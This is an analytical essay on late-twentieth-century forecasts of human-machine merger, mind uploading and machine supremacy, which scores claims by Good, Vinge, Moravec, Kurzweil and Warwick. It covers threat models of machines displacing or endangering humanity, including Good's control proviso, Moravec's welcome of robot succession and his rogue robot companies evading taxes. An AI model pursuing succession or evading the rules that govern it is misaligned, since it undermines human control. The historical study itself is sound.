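# Late twentieth-century predictions of human-machine merger and machine threat, and how they fared

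## What was predicted, by whom, and how to judge it

Between about 1980 and 2000, roboticists, mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and journalists published many forecasts about people and intelligent machines. Some expected human minds to merge with computers. Some expected machines to overtake humanity and then push it aside or destroy it. Others thought the merger had already happened, since people could no longer manage without their machines. Machine intelligence is the ability of a computer or robot to do things that require thought in a person, whether or not the machine is conscious.

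Three separate questions lie behind the forecasts, and it is easy to run them together.

Some people predicted that machine intelligence would become part of human minds. This is usually called merger, a word that covers quite different procedures. A surgeon might implant a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the nervous system into a computer or sends signals back. An interface outside the body might become so fast and so closely integrated with its user that person and computer worked as one. Or, in mind uploading, someone might copy the working pattern of a brain into a computer, where the person would supposedly carry on.

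The question of whether machine intelligence would threaten humanity covers extinction, loss of control, and succession, in which intelligent machines replace humanity as its heirs. A few writers looked forward to succession, so a fair tally has to allow that a forecaster could predict the end of the human species without considering it a threat.

Whether people and machines were already codependent depends on whether people could manage without machines and whether machines could be built or kept running without people. The word "cyborg" is ambiguous. It literally means a being made partly of living tissue and partly of machine, but cultural theorists stretched it to cover anyone whose life is bound up with machines. Some philosophers went further with the thesis of the extended mind, which holds that an outside tool can be a literal part of a person's mind if the person uses it the way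 they use memory or thought. If they are right, heavy reliance on a computer may already be a kind of merger, even without surgery.

### What the writers inherited

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March 1960, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" before many years had passed. He compared them to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree has no other pollinator, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree, so neither can do without the other.

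The coupling Licklider proposed was modest by later standards and involved no brain implant. In 1957 he had tried to log his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: looking things up, plotting graphs, converting other people's figures into comparable form. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He thought a computer could take over the clerical work while the person chose the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. They would communicate through a display on which both could write, and perhaps through speech.

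He also did not expect the partnership to last, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500."

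In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the argument that most later forecasts of machine supremacy repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

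The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He did not explain how he got this figure, which matters because the intelligence explosion would be slow or would not start if the step from human to superhuman ability were very expensive. He was also unsure whether the result would be good. He put the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but a few pages later he allowed that the human race might become redundant.

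Forecasters used the falling price of computing to put dates on such speculations. Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted 65,000 components on a single chip by 1975, and home computers as one of the results. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, which implied a doubling every 12 months. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, later found that the cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after 1980. Those are logarithmic rates, so after 1980 each year's price was about 53 percent of the previous year's ($e^{-0.64} \approx 0.53$). At that rate the price falls by a factor of about 600 in a decade, compared with about 40 at the earlier rate. Many of the best-known forecasts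 appeared between 1985 and 1995, when prices fell by 74 percent a year, the steepest rate in his series, so the forecasters were extrapolating from the fastest decline on record.

Forecasters often measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a late-1970s computer, rates one MIPS. Nordhaus estimates that this is roughly 150 million times the speed of a person calculating by hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec used MIPS to estimate when computers would match the brain. But "human equivalence" can mean matching either the brain's raw computing power or what a person can do, and the price curve is evidence only about raw power.

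### Who wrote, and where

Most of these writers addressed the general public, in trade books and magazines. The best-known essay of the period, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), began as a talk at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and earlier ways of forecasting fail. He used "Intelligence Amplification", or IA, for raising human ability with computers and networks, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind. He had tried out the idea of the Singularity a decade earlier. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

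*Wired* covered the subject regularly. In the magazine's *Out of Control* (1993), the critic Mark Dery talked with Mark Pauline, whose San Francisco group staged battles between machines, and with Manuel De Landa, who wrote *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991). De Landa had compared the people who serve the military machine to "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flower". The image is close to Licklider's fig tree, but without its reassurance. Two years later, in *Superhumanism* (1995), Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for the October issue.

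These authors were closely connected. Vinge's essay draws on Good and Moravec, and Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making the same claims for thirty years. Agreement among several of these authors therefore does not count as independent confirmation.

### The Elon University database

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements by 1,000 people, all from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor there, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and with funding from Elon and Pew Research. According to the university, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" and another eight months searching books, periodicals and the web for those names. They also collected predictions by other people that they found during the search.

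The collection is useful but lopsided. The team was looking for predictions about the internet, so it included predictions about robots and implants only incidentally. The compilers acknowledge that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who had each written a whole book of predictions, are overrepresented. They did not grade the predictions, because in 2003 they thought it was too soon to call most of them right or wrong.

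Elon University's database of early 1990s predictions has a "Human-Machine Interaction" category under Community/Culture. According to the university's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, coders filed each statement only under the category it fitted best, and they kept a separate category for intelligent agents and artificial intelligence under another topic. A reader who looks only at "Human-Machine Interaction" may therefore miss relevant material. The category includes the historian Mark Poster's remark in October 1994 that people were "already well on the way toward cyborg identity" through simple reliance on machines. It also includes a passage from *Life on the Screen* (1995) in which the psychologist Sherry Turkle asks how far people had themselves become cyborgs.

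Elon University's entries need checking against the originals. One attributes to Pauline the remark that technical systems had grown too complicated to control by reason, and that people should turn to intuition "if we want to avoid our own destruction and regain control". Its context line credits the article to Paul Saffo, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future. In the conversation Wired printed, Pauline does make the remark, but Saffo does not appear.

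Elon University's short version of Moravec's interview begins "By 2030" and goes on to describe robots that pass skills to one another over the net. In the longer extract below it, 2030 is the date for a robot that can plan and look ahead, and the sharing of skills has no date. Much of the wording is also Platt's paraphrase. Other reference sites have similar faults. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, for example, dates the *Omni* piece to January 1993, ten years late. An error of that size can make a missed forecast look as if it could still come true on time.

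### One author, several answers

The table sets seven authors against the three questions. "Mixed" covers answers that are partial, conditional or pulled in two directions.

| Author and date | Would machine intelligence become part of human minds? | Would it threaten humanity? | Were people and machines already codependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | Mixed: a close partnership, from outside the head and for a time | No | No: true symbiosis did not yet exist |
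| Good, 1965 | Mixed: a close partnership until the machine arrives | Mixed: it might save the human race or make it redundant | No answer |
| De Landa, 1991 | Mixed: he hoped for a symbiosis | Mixed: people might serve the war machine, or both sides might gain | Yes: the machines need people in order to reproduce |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes: IA was probably the easier road | Yes: extinction was possible | Mixed: computer systems relied on the help people gave each other online |
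| Poster, 1994 | Mixed: a cyborg identity, through reliance | No answer | Yes |
| Moravec, 1995 | Mixed: people can change themselves, and can also build "robot children" | Mixed: robots would displace people, which did not worry him | No answer |
| Turkle, 1995 | Mixed: the line between person and machine was blurring | No answer | Mixed: she put it as a question |

None of the four authors here who expected machines to outstrip people (Licklider, Good, Vinge and Moravec) ruled out merger. Licklider and Good expected a stage of close partnership before machines pulled ahead, and Vinge thought such a partnership might itself lead to greater-than-human intelligence.

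### Rules for scoring

A forecast can be judged only if it has a date, and Good usually gave one. In a 1959 report, quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Neither machine arrived in time. Because he offered odds rather than a certainty, the misses count against him but don't quite refute him. Other forecasters are harder to judge. In *Futurist predictions*, the blogger Dan Luu graded well-known futurists and found that Jacque Fresco had mostly predicted things too distant to assess, and that Buckminster Fuller had made too few predictions to rate.

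The claim must also be checkable. Good wrote that by 1980 large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1980s ran at about eight million cycles per second, and the median did not pass a billion until after 2000. Large computers were faster than the median, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. No outcome could show that Pauline's advice to rely on intuition was wrong. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995, in the extract at Elon University, that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, smarter ones will soon follow and the human era will end. Nobody can check that prediction until people make such machines.

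This report uses December 2026 as the cutoff for deciding whether a prediction's deadline has passed. In his abstract, Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. In the body of the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave those years to avoid the vagueness of "thirty years from now", so they are the fairer test, and they leave him four more years. Moravec's forecast that by around 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots is also still open. An open forecast can only be judged to be on or off course. Claims of codependence have no deadline because they describe conditions at the time the author wrote. The test for them is evidence about how people and machines lived then, and whether the reliance has since deepened.

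Finally, a forecast of what machines can do differs from a forecast of what people will choose. Moravec's sentence about jobs is a claim about ability, and it could come true even if patients still insist on a human nurse. Licklider made both kinds of forecast. He correctly expected that within 10 or 15 years a network of computer centres might serve many users at once, and ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, was running by about 1970. He also supposed, wrongly, that a company president would work closely with a computer only as a hobby, reasoning that business usually moves slowly enough to leave time for briefings and conferences, and that specialists could deal with the machine.

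Brain implants show how large the gap can be between what is technically possible and what actually happens. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Melissa Bauman (2020) reviewed forecasts that 82 experts had made for the RAND Corporation in 1964. She noted that nobody had yet put information directly into a human brain, although Pentagon researchers had done it with mice. Doing it in humans requires better engineering and people who are willing to have the operation. Vinge thought the distinction between what can happen and what will happen would hardly matter for superhuman intelligence, because competition between countries and companies was so strong that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". This is a prediction about how people will behave, and it would be refuted only if everyone able to build such a machine held back.

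## The view that people would join with machines

Vinge thought nobody could stop superhuman machines from arriving. If he was right, people could still choose whether to stand by or take part, and the case for merger starts from that choice. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) looked forward to a much longer life, perhaps a few eons of exploring the universe, but was disappointed at the thought that machines would upstage him. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it staring at ultra-intelligent machines that described their discoveries "in baby-talk that we can understand". He wanted people to be "full, unfettered players".

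This argument works even if the machines are perfectly kind, because unaltered people would still be spectators. It assumes that machines will overtake people and that a person can survive the change and enjoy the result. Advocates of merger mostly took the first assumption for granted but had far more trouble with the second.

### Vinge and intelligence amplification

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might appear. Researchers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

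He called the routes through networks and interfaces IA, and thought it "very likely" that they were much easier than pure artificial intelligence. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on human abilities ought to be easier than working out what people really are and then making machines that are all of that. He also thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. As a biological precedent, he cited Lynn Margulis's argument that mutualism, or cooperation between species, was a great driving force in evolution.

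This is a good argument that IA is easy to start. It is a weaker argument about how far IA can go, because IA still depends on a human brain. Moravec pointed out that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever speed them up to match computer components, which switch billions of times a second. If he was right, even a person with an excellent interface would be slower than the computer they worked with.

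A computer science department could have started on most of Vinge's proposed projects in 1993. Chess programs could already beat almost all human players, but he asked how much work had gone into using that power to help a human play even better. He suggested that some tournaments admit human-computer teams, which might do for intelligence amplification what admitting computers had done for artificial intelligence. He wanted similar teams for hill-climbing problems, in which a program looks for the best solution by making one small improvement after another. With a good display, a person might use intuition to guide the search. He also wanted users of decision-support software to guide the program as well as receive its answers.

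Vinge also suggested developing an interface that would let people use computers and networks without sitting at a desk. He noted that many people were already working on this because it made obvious economic sense. For groupware, the software that teams share over a local network, he proposed treating the group as a "combination organism" and inventing a kind of "Rules of Order" for it. The software might keep a meeting focused and separate each member's expertise from their ego. He meant this for working teams, and warned that in politics such automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

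Vinge thought the Internet, as a joint human and machine tool, was moving fastest of all and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for *Whole Earth Review*, kept the point about speed but left out that prediction and the warning about politics, which made the proposal slightly tamer than the one the NASA audience received.

Vinge was more cautious about wiring computers to nerves. He expected artificial limbs to come first, since engineers could already make devices that passed signals between nerve and silicon. A direct link to the brain seemed feasible to him if it carried little information, because people learn flexibly enough that surgeons might not have to hit exact targets. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only select options from menus. At eight bits per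 character, that is about twelve characters a second, close to the pace of ordinary speech.

Plugging into the optic nerve might give about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times as much. Vinge wrote that researchers would first need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". In Moravec's account of the retina, about a million fibres leave the eye, each carrying some ten results a second, so Vinge's megabit comes to only one bit per fibre per second.

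Vinge thought that adding a fast channel to the brain's existing paths would be "vastly more intractable" than using one of those paths. He was sure that inserting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not work. He wondered whether the grid could be present while the brain was forming, and suggested experiments on animal embryos, though he expected no success with intelligence amplification in the first years. The obstacles he described are all biological or surgical, and cheaper computing does little to remove them. The falling computing prices behind many forecasts of the period are therefore poor evidence for when such links would arrive.

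Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than building artificial minds, since people would at least take part in what followed. In the end, he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity". He wrote that even an Internet that woke up along with all mankind could be seen as a nightmare.

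Vinge argued that a system with a human inside it would have human rivalries as well as human sympathies, and much more power to act on those rivalries. The only reason he gave to expect kindness from a machine built from scratch was that it would lack human ancestry. In the best outcome he could imagine, "humans themselves would become their own successors" and would treat unaltered people well.

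### Moravec's surgery

Moravec wanted to do without the brain altogether. He considered redesigning people genetically, but they would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and would still think with neurons. He called the result "just a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a human brain into a robot body would leave the person with the same limited intelligence. So he asked whether there was a way "to get our mind out of our brain".

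Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, answered with a thought experiment, which he retold the following year in *After Life*. A patient lies awake beside a computer powerful enough to match a human brain but with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand on the brain's surface. Microscopic instruments in the hand map the chemistry of the first few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. Using these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are wired, the surgeon writes a program that models the top layer of tissue. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly.

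The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button to compare, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and cuts away the tissue, which now has no effect. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and the surgeon starts on the next layer. That layer's simulation exchanges signals with the first one and with the remaining brain.

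Eventually the skull is empty, but the patient has not even lost their train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body dies. After a moment of silence and darkness, the patient wakes in a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

In an earlier version, published in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), the surgeon replaces the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would take about 27 years. Moravec insisted that the story was more than a philosophical illustration. He considered such transfers "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future", a timeframe too vague to score.

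The button is a weaker test than it seems, because if the simulation sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will keep saying that nothing has changed, regardless of what, if anything, the patient feels. The philosopher John Searle's objection that running a program is not enough to produce understanding applies here.

Moravec offered other methods for readers who disliked the surgery. A scanner might read the whole brain at once, and someone could build a new person from the data. Or a person might wear a computer like a pair of glasses for most of their life, while it learned to imitate them well enough to fool their friends on the phone. When the person died, somebody would install the computer in a mechanical body, and it would take over their life.

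He also proposed cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and connecting both severed ends to a computer. Surgeons had cut this bundle to treat epilepsy, with surprisingly few ill effects. The computer would carry messages between the two halves, learn from them and begin to add its own. As the brain failed with age, the computer would take over its work.

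Moravec found a still gentler method in Vinge's novel *True Names* (1981), where hackers enter a computer network through machines that read and induce brain waves. One hacker, an old woman with advancing senility, writes programs to replace her abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies. The novel joins the two men's ideas, since her intelligence amplification becomes mind uploading with no single moment of transfer.

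Moravec began *Pigs in Cyberspace*, an essay from the early 1990s, by predicting that within a few decades people would spend more time in virtual realities and remote-controlled bodies than in their immediate surroundings. As the original body weakened with age, its owner might compensate by turning up a sort of volume control.

### A person as a pattern

Many people who accept that such a transfer is possible still say that the patient dies in it. The copy may believe it is the patient, but it is an impostor, and its adventures are no comfort to the corpse. Moravec called this view "body identity", because it ties a person to the continued existence of particular bodily stuff. He set against it a view he called "pattern identity", and his argument can be laid out in four steps:

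1. A mind is entirely the result of interacting matter, with nothing added from outside.
2. What makes someone the person they are is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. The material that carries the process does not matter. ("The rest is mere jelly.")
3. Different machinery can carry the same process.
4. Therefore anyone who preserves the process preserves the person.

Moravec's argument depends mostly on the claim about jelly, which does not follow from the claim about matter. Someone who believes in body identity can agree that minds come from matter and still hold that this particular mind comes from this particular matter. Moravec needed a separate reason, and he drew one from how people count messages. He typed the sentence "I am not jelly" and noted that it passed from his brain through the keyboard and a great many circuits into a pile of printed books. He thought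 it most useful to say that there was still only one message, which would survive until the last written copy was lost and nobody could reconstruct it from memory, and he claimed that a person is like that message.

Moravec used examples from computing to support the idea that different machinery can carry the same process. Some supercomputer designs would let a program move between processors while it ran. A compiler can rewrite a program so thoroughly that no step of the original survives, though the program still reaches the same results. Moravec held that a simulated person treated this way would remain intact. He cheerfully accepted that this made the mind sound a lot like a soul, which explains the title of his essay.

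His argument fits some of the methods he lists better than others. The surgeon copies what goes on inside the brain, so the process plausibly survives. A computer worn like a pair of glasses learns mainly from what its owner does, and it might produce the same behaviour by a different process. If so, the pattern view implies that the computer may not be that person.

### Two copies

The surgery is persuasive partly because the surgeon removes each layer of the brain before starting on the next, so there are never two patients. But once a mind is a program, somebody can run it on two machines, and Moravec addressed this with another thought experiment. A matter transmitter scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. If two receivers pick up the signal, which of the two people who step out is the traveller?

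On the body view, neither woman in the receivers is the traveller, because the transmitter killed the original. Moravec thought both were. Mind Matters (2025) restates the standard objection with a man named Smith, whose pattern ends up in three bodies. If identity follows the pattern, all three are Smith, yet one person cannot be three people in three places. Likewise, if the traveller is the same person as each of the two women, then the women are the same person as each other. But one can catch a cold or die while the other does not.

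Moravec tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the copies become different people over time. When the traveller arrives, he argued, the two copies are still one person, just as two printings of a sentence are one message. Killing either copy immediately would lose nothing, because the other could still think and do everything the traveller might have. But the copies then begin to diverge, and anyone who killed one after both had lived for a year would be "the murderer of a unique human being". Moravec could not say exactly when one person became two, and compared the question to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

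This explains the moment of arrival fairly well, but not what has become of the traveller a year later. By then there are two different people. The traveller cannot be identical to both, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. The natural solution is to give up strict identity and say that people survive to a greater or lesser degree. Moravec came close to saying this when he discussed backups. He wrote that a recent tape would hold "a slightly different person", but that most of the original person would survive a fatal accident.

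Philosophers can also avoid the contradiction by adding a condition. In the usual theory of psychological continuity, as Pruss (2006) states it in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, a person survives in a new body if their memories and personality go there, the old brain is destroyed "and no other copies were made". Strangely, the traveller's survival would then depend on whether someone elsewhere had switched on a second receiver, even though doing so did not affect the person in the first.

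An advocate of uploading could admit that the original dies and only the memories live on. Mind Matters asks why anyone would then bother to upload. That is a fair question about Moravec's case for merger, since he wanted to be a participant himself. Someone who only wants worthy heirs can ignore the puzzle, but no longer has the main reason to prefer merger to building separate machines.

### Would the person last?

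Moravec expected that if the pattern view was correct and the transfer worked, the uploaded person would begin changing almost at once. At a thousand times the original speed, a month would feel like about 80 years, so one of the first jobs would be to delay boredom. The person would next need more memory. People would then start to merge memories with one another, because someone else would often have better skills to offer. He wrote, "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that it would be hard to draw a strict line between an individual and a community.

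This is awkward for someone who thinks a person is a pattern, because by the same reasoning, replacing enough of the pattern replaces the person. In 1986 Moravec more or less accepted this. He reasoned that survival in the long run would require changes that nobody had chosen, and concluded that it "makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carried on humanity's heritage alone or in partnership with copies of people. That removes much of the reason for people to join with machines, unless the appeal lies in the early stages.

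Moravec's doubts about enhanced humans had hardened by 1993. In a passage that Filiss quotes in *Uploading*, he wrote that people might buy programs from artificial minds to replace their innermost mental processes, and so gradually turn into something much like those minds. The resulting bodiless mind might be wonderful, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss, who opposes uploading, took this as the end of pattern identity. That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone might stop being human and still be the same individual. The passage is still a large concession, because Moravec had presented merger as a way for "you and I, personally" to share in the future.

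Vinge had the same worry. He thought a mind would have to grow to live indefinitely, since one that stayed the same size would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But when it had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

### Kurzweil's dates

Vinge and Moravec left the timing of merger vague, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave it a timetable in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He devoted a chapter each to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, writing about each year in the present tense. The table lists his main claims about implants and merger.

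| Year | Implants | People and machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cochlear implants are very effective and widely used. Retinal implants exist but have limitations, and only a small share of blind people use them. | People wear displays in their glasses or contact lenses. Some are starting to have relationships with automated personalities. |
| 2029 | High-bandwidth connections to the brain have reached perfection. Implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning are becoming available. Cochlear implants are everywhere and link their users to the worldwide network. | No sharp division remains between the human world and the machine world. |
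| 2099 | People who still think with neurons use implants as a matter of course. | Humans who exist as software vastly outnumber those with neurons. No clear distinction between humans and computers remains. |

The implants Kurzweil predicted for 2019 are medical devices, and two of those claims are quite restrained. For 2029 he predicted implants that improve the memory and reasoning of healthy people. This is the boldest step in his timetable, and Vinge's account of the electrode problem suggests why. Kurzweil also expected that by then a connection would let a computer take over part of a person's long-term memory, which is much closer to the kind Vinge called "vastly more intractable" than to a slow link for stroke patients. As of December 2026, the 2029 claims have three years left.

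Kurzweil limited what implants would do by 2029. People still cannot download knowledge directly and have to study. At the end of each chapter he talks with Molly, an invented woman who lives through the century. In 2029 she has just spent three years preparing to sit in on a census commission. She says her implants helped, but learning was as tedious as in college. Her new spinal implants, which simulate touch, have glitches. Kurzweil admitted that the chapter was fun to write because he didn't "have to worry about being embarrassed for at least a few decades".

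Kurzweil predicted that by 2099 people without implants would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues" with people who have them. This resembles Moravec's point about baby-talk, but applies it to relations among humans. It also makes merger look less like a free choice. Kurzweil expected opposition. In his forecast for 2029, groups that reject neural implants name themselves after the 1813 trial of the Luddites at York, and they have some influence on the census but do not stop any of the changes. In a dialogue set in 2099, he tells Molly that it is hard to compete with people who have gone over to the other side, and she agrees that this is why most people have done so.

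Technicians scanned Molly's own brain and rebuilt it in portions over about a decade, much as in Moravec's surgery. She has since merged with George, who began as her software assistant. Kurzweil asks whether the original Molly might have carried on separately and become someone else. Molly replies that her contemporaries settled that question at least twenty years earlier, but she never explains how.

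Kurzweil presses Molly harder when she mentions a movement for the right to destroy every copy of one's own mind. He points out that the authorities could secretly keep a copy and revive it later, and the person who had wanted to die would never know. He asks whether that contradicts the idea that an uploaded mind is the same continuing person, and Molly tells him he wouldn't understand. Kurzweil deserves credit for raising the difficulty, but he had no better answer to it than Moravec did. He was stricter than Moravec about what counts as a transfer. In the 2029 dialogue he tells Molly that imitating a personality "just doesn't cut it" and that only a full neural scan will do, which would rule out Moravec's talking glasses.

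### Warwick's implants

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, went beyond writing about merger and had a surgeon put a silicon chip in his arm in August 1998. His *Wired* article *Cyborg 1.0* (Warwick, 2000) opens with "I was born human" and calls this "an accident of fate" that he believed people had the power to change. The chip communicated by radio with antennas around his department, so a computer could track him through the building. A voice box said "Hello" at the main entrance, his laboratory door opened as he approached, and the lights went on.

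Rudall (1999), in *Cyber-humans*, reported Warwick's claim to be the world's first cyborg. Warwick was not literally the first, since people had lived with pacemakers for decades. His implanted chip signalled his location to the building, which a card in his pocket could have done as well. It had no connection to his nerves, so it was not a brain-computer interface.

According to Live Science's *Who was the first cyborg?*, surgeons fitted the 2002 implant by firing 100 silicon spikes, tipped with platinum electrodes, into Warwick's nervous system through his left forearm. Signals could now pass in both directions, so he could control robots over the internet and sense ultrasound. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes the best-known demonstration, in which he squeezed his hand into a fist at Columbia University in New York and a robotic hand in his Reading laboratory, 3,400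 miles away, made the same movement. "My body was effectively extended over the Internet", he said.

Some of the coverage exaggerated what Warwick had done. Motherboard's *The Cyborg Kevin Warwick Is the World's First Human Robot Hybrid* reported that the 1998 chip let him turn on lights by snapping his fingers, but in his own account the lights responded to his position. It also reported that his wife's brain waves took control of his body, although his electrodes were in his arm. Journalists also disagreed about what he wanted. DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) reported that he wished to be a machine, while Motherboard reported that he wished to be a better human.

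He ran the experiments out of the same fear of being left behind that moved Moravec, but he saw a greater threat from machines. He was certain that people who did not upgrade themselves would fall behind their own robots, or suffer something worse. He told Motherboard that people would someday turn on a machine and be unable to turn it off. He gave no date for this, so the prediction cannot be judged late. He hoped that people who had joined with machines could outwit the superintelligent ones.

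The 2002 experiment showed that a healthy person could send nerve signals to a distant machine and receive signals from one, which is close to what Vinge had expected from work on artificial limbs. It is little evidence for the larger hope that joining with machines would let people outwit a superintelligent one. That would take better memory and reasoning, and Warwick's hundred electrodes carried only signals for movement and sensation in one arm.

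## The view that machines would replace people, and should

Warwick wanted people to join with machines so that the machines would not defeat them, but Moravec expected the machines to win and thought people should be pleased about it. When Platt visited him in 1995, Moravec was designing a household robot that could find its way through cluttered rooms. His forecast that machines would replace people starts with robots of that kind, and he gave it at least a 50 percent chance of coming true.

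### Four generations of robots

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) modelled his timetable on animal evolution. He recalled that in the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned could match first-year college students, whereas even the most advanced robots needed hours to locate a handful of blocks and lift them. He thought evolution explained the difference, because animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas rational thinking is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He expected robots to gain abilities in roughly the order that animals had, with reasoning last.

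| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | Date given to Platt in 1995 | Onboard computing power | Animal class | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Around 2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Seeing, handling objects and moving about in ordinary places |
| Second | 2010–2020 | By 2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | By 2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a model of the world |
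| Fourth | 2030–2040 | By 2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

Moravec later picked particular animals, the lizard, mouse, monkey and human, according to the essayist Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list generated for a journalist in 2026.

The dates he gave Platt fall at the end of each decade in the 1993 timetable. But in 1993 he had also written of "second-generation robots of 2010", ten years earlier than the date he gave Platt. Anyone scoring the forecast has to choose which dates to use, and the later ones are more favorable to him.

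He illustrated how the generations differ with a robot that cannot finish a step in a recipe because the work surface is too small. A first-generation robot, which he thought would have "the personality of a washing machine", keeps failing until its owner rearranges the kitchen or gets new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts but usually finds a way. A third-generation robot practises in simulation and probably succeeds on its first real attempt. It can also watch a person do a job and write its own program to imitate them.

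Moravec's fourth generation of robots could turn a very general order, such as "earn a living", "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot", into a detailed plan. The last order would start the loop Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines, but it would begin with a household robot rather than an ultraintelligent machine.

Robots would also learn from one another. Platt called building a model of the everyday world the hardest problem in artificial intelligence, because a machine has to learn even that people wear raincoats in wet weather. But a robot that had learned a fact or skill could send it to the others over the net. Thousands or millions of robots could divide the work, and before long they would not need people to show them how to do anything.

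Moravec expected the first universal robots to work in factories, warehouses and offices, and to reach some households as prices fell. He told Platt that people would be deciding whether to buy a housecleaning robot "in the next decade", or by about 2005. By around 2010 he expected robots that could clean a bathroom or repair a car.

### From early retirement to "wildlife"

Once robots could do every job better than people, companies would need no human staff, and people would have no wages. Moravec proposed taxing the companies to pay everyone a pension for life. He thought industry would produce enough wealth for the pension to start at birth.

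Platt asked whether robot companies programmed to compete would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes. Moravec admitted that some might. He said law-abiding companies would have to suppress the rogues, by force if necessary, and any company that grew dangerously large would be broken up under antitrust rules. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to fix the failure of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people set it up, and that crafting the machines and the corporate laws to control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

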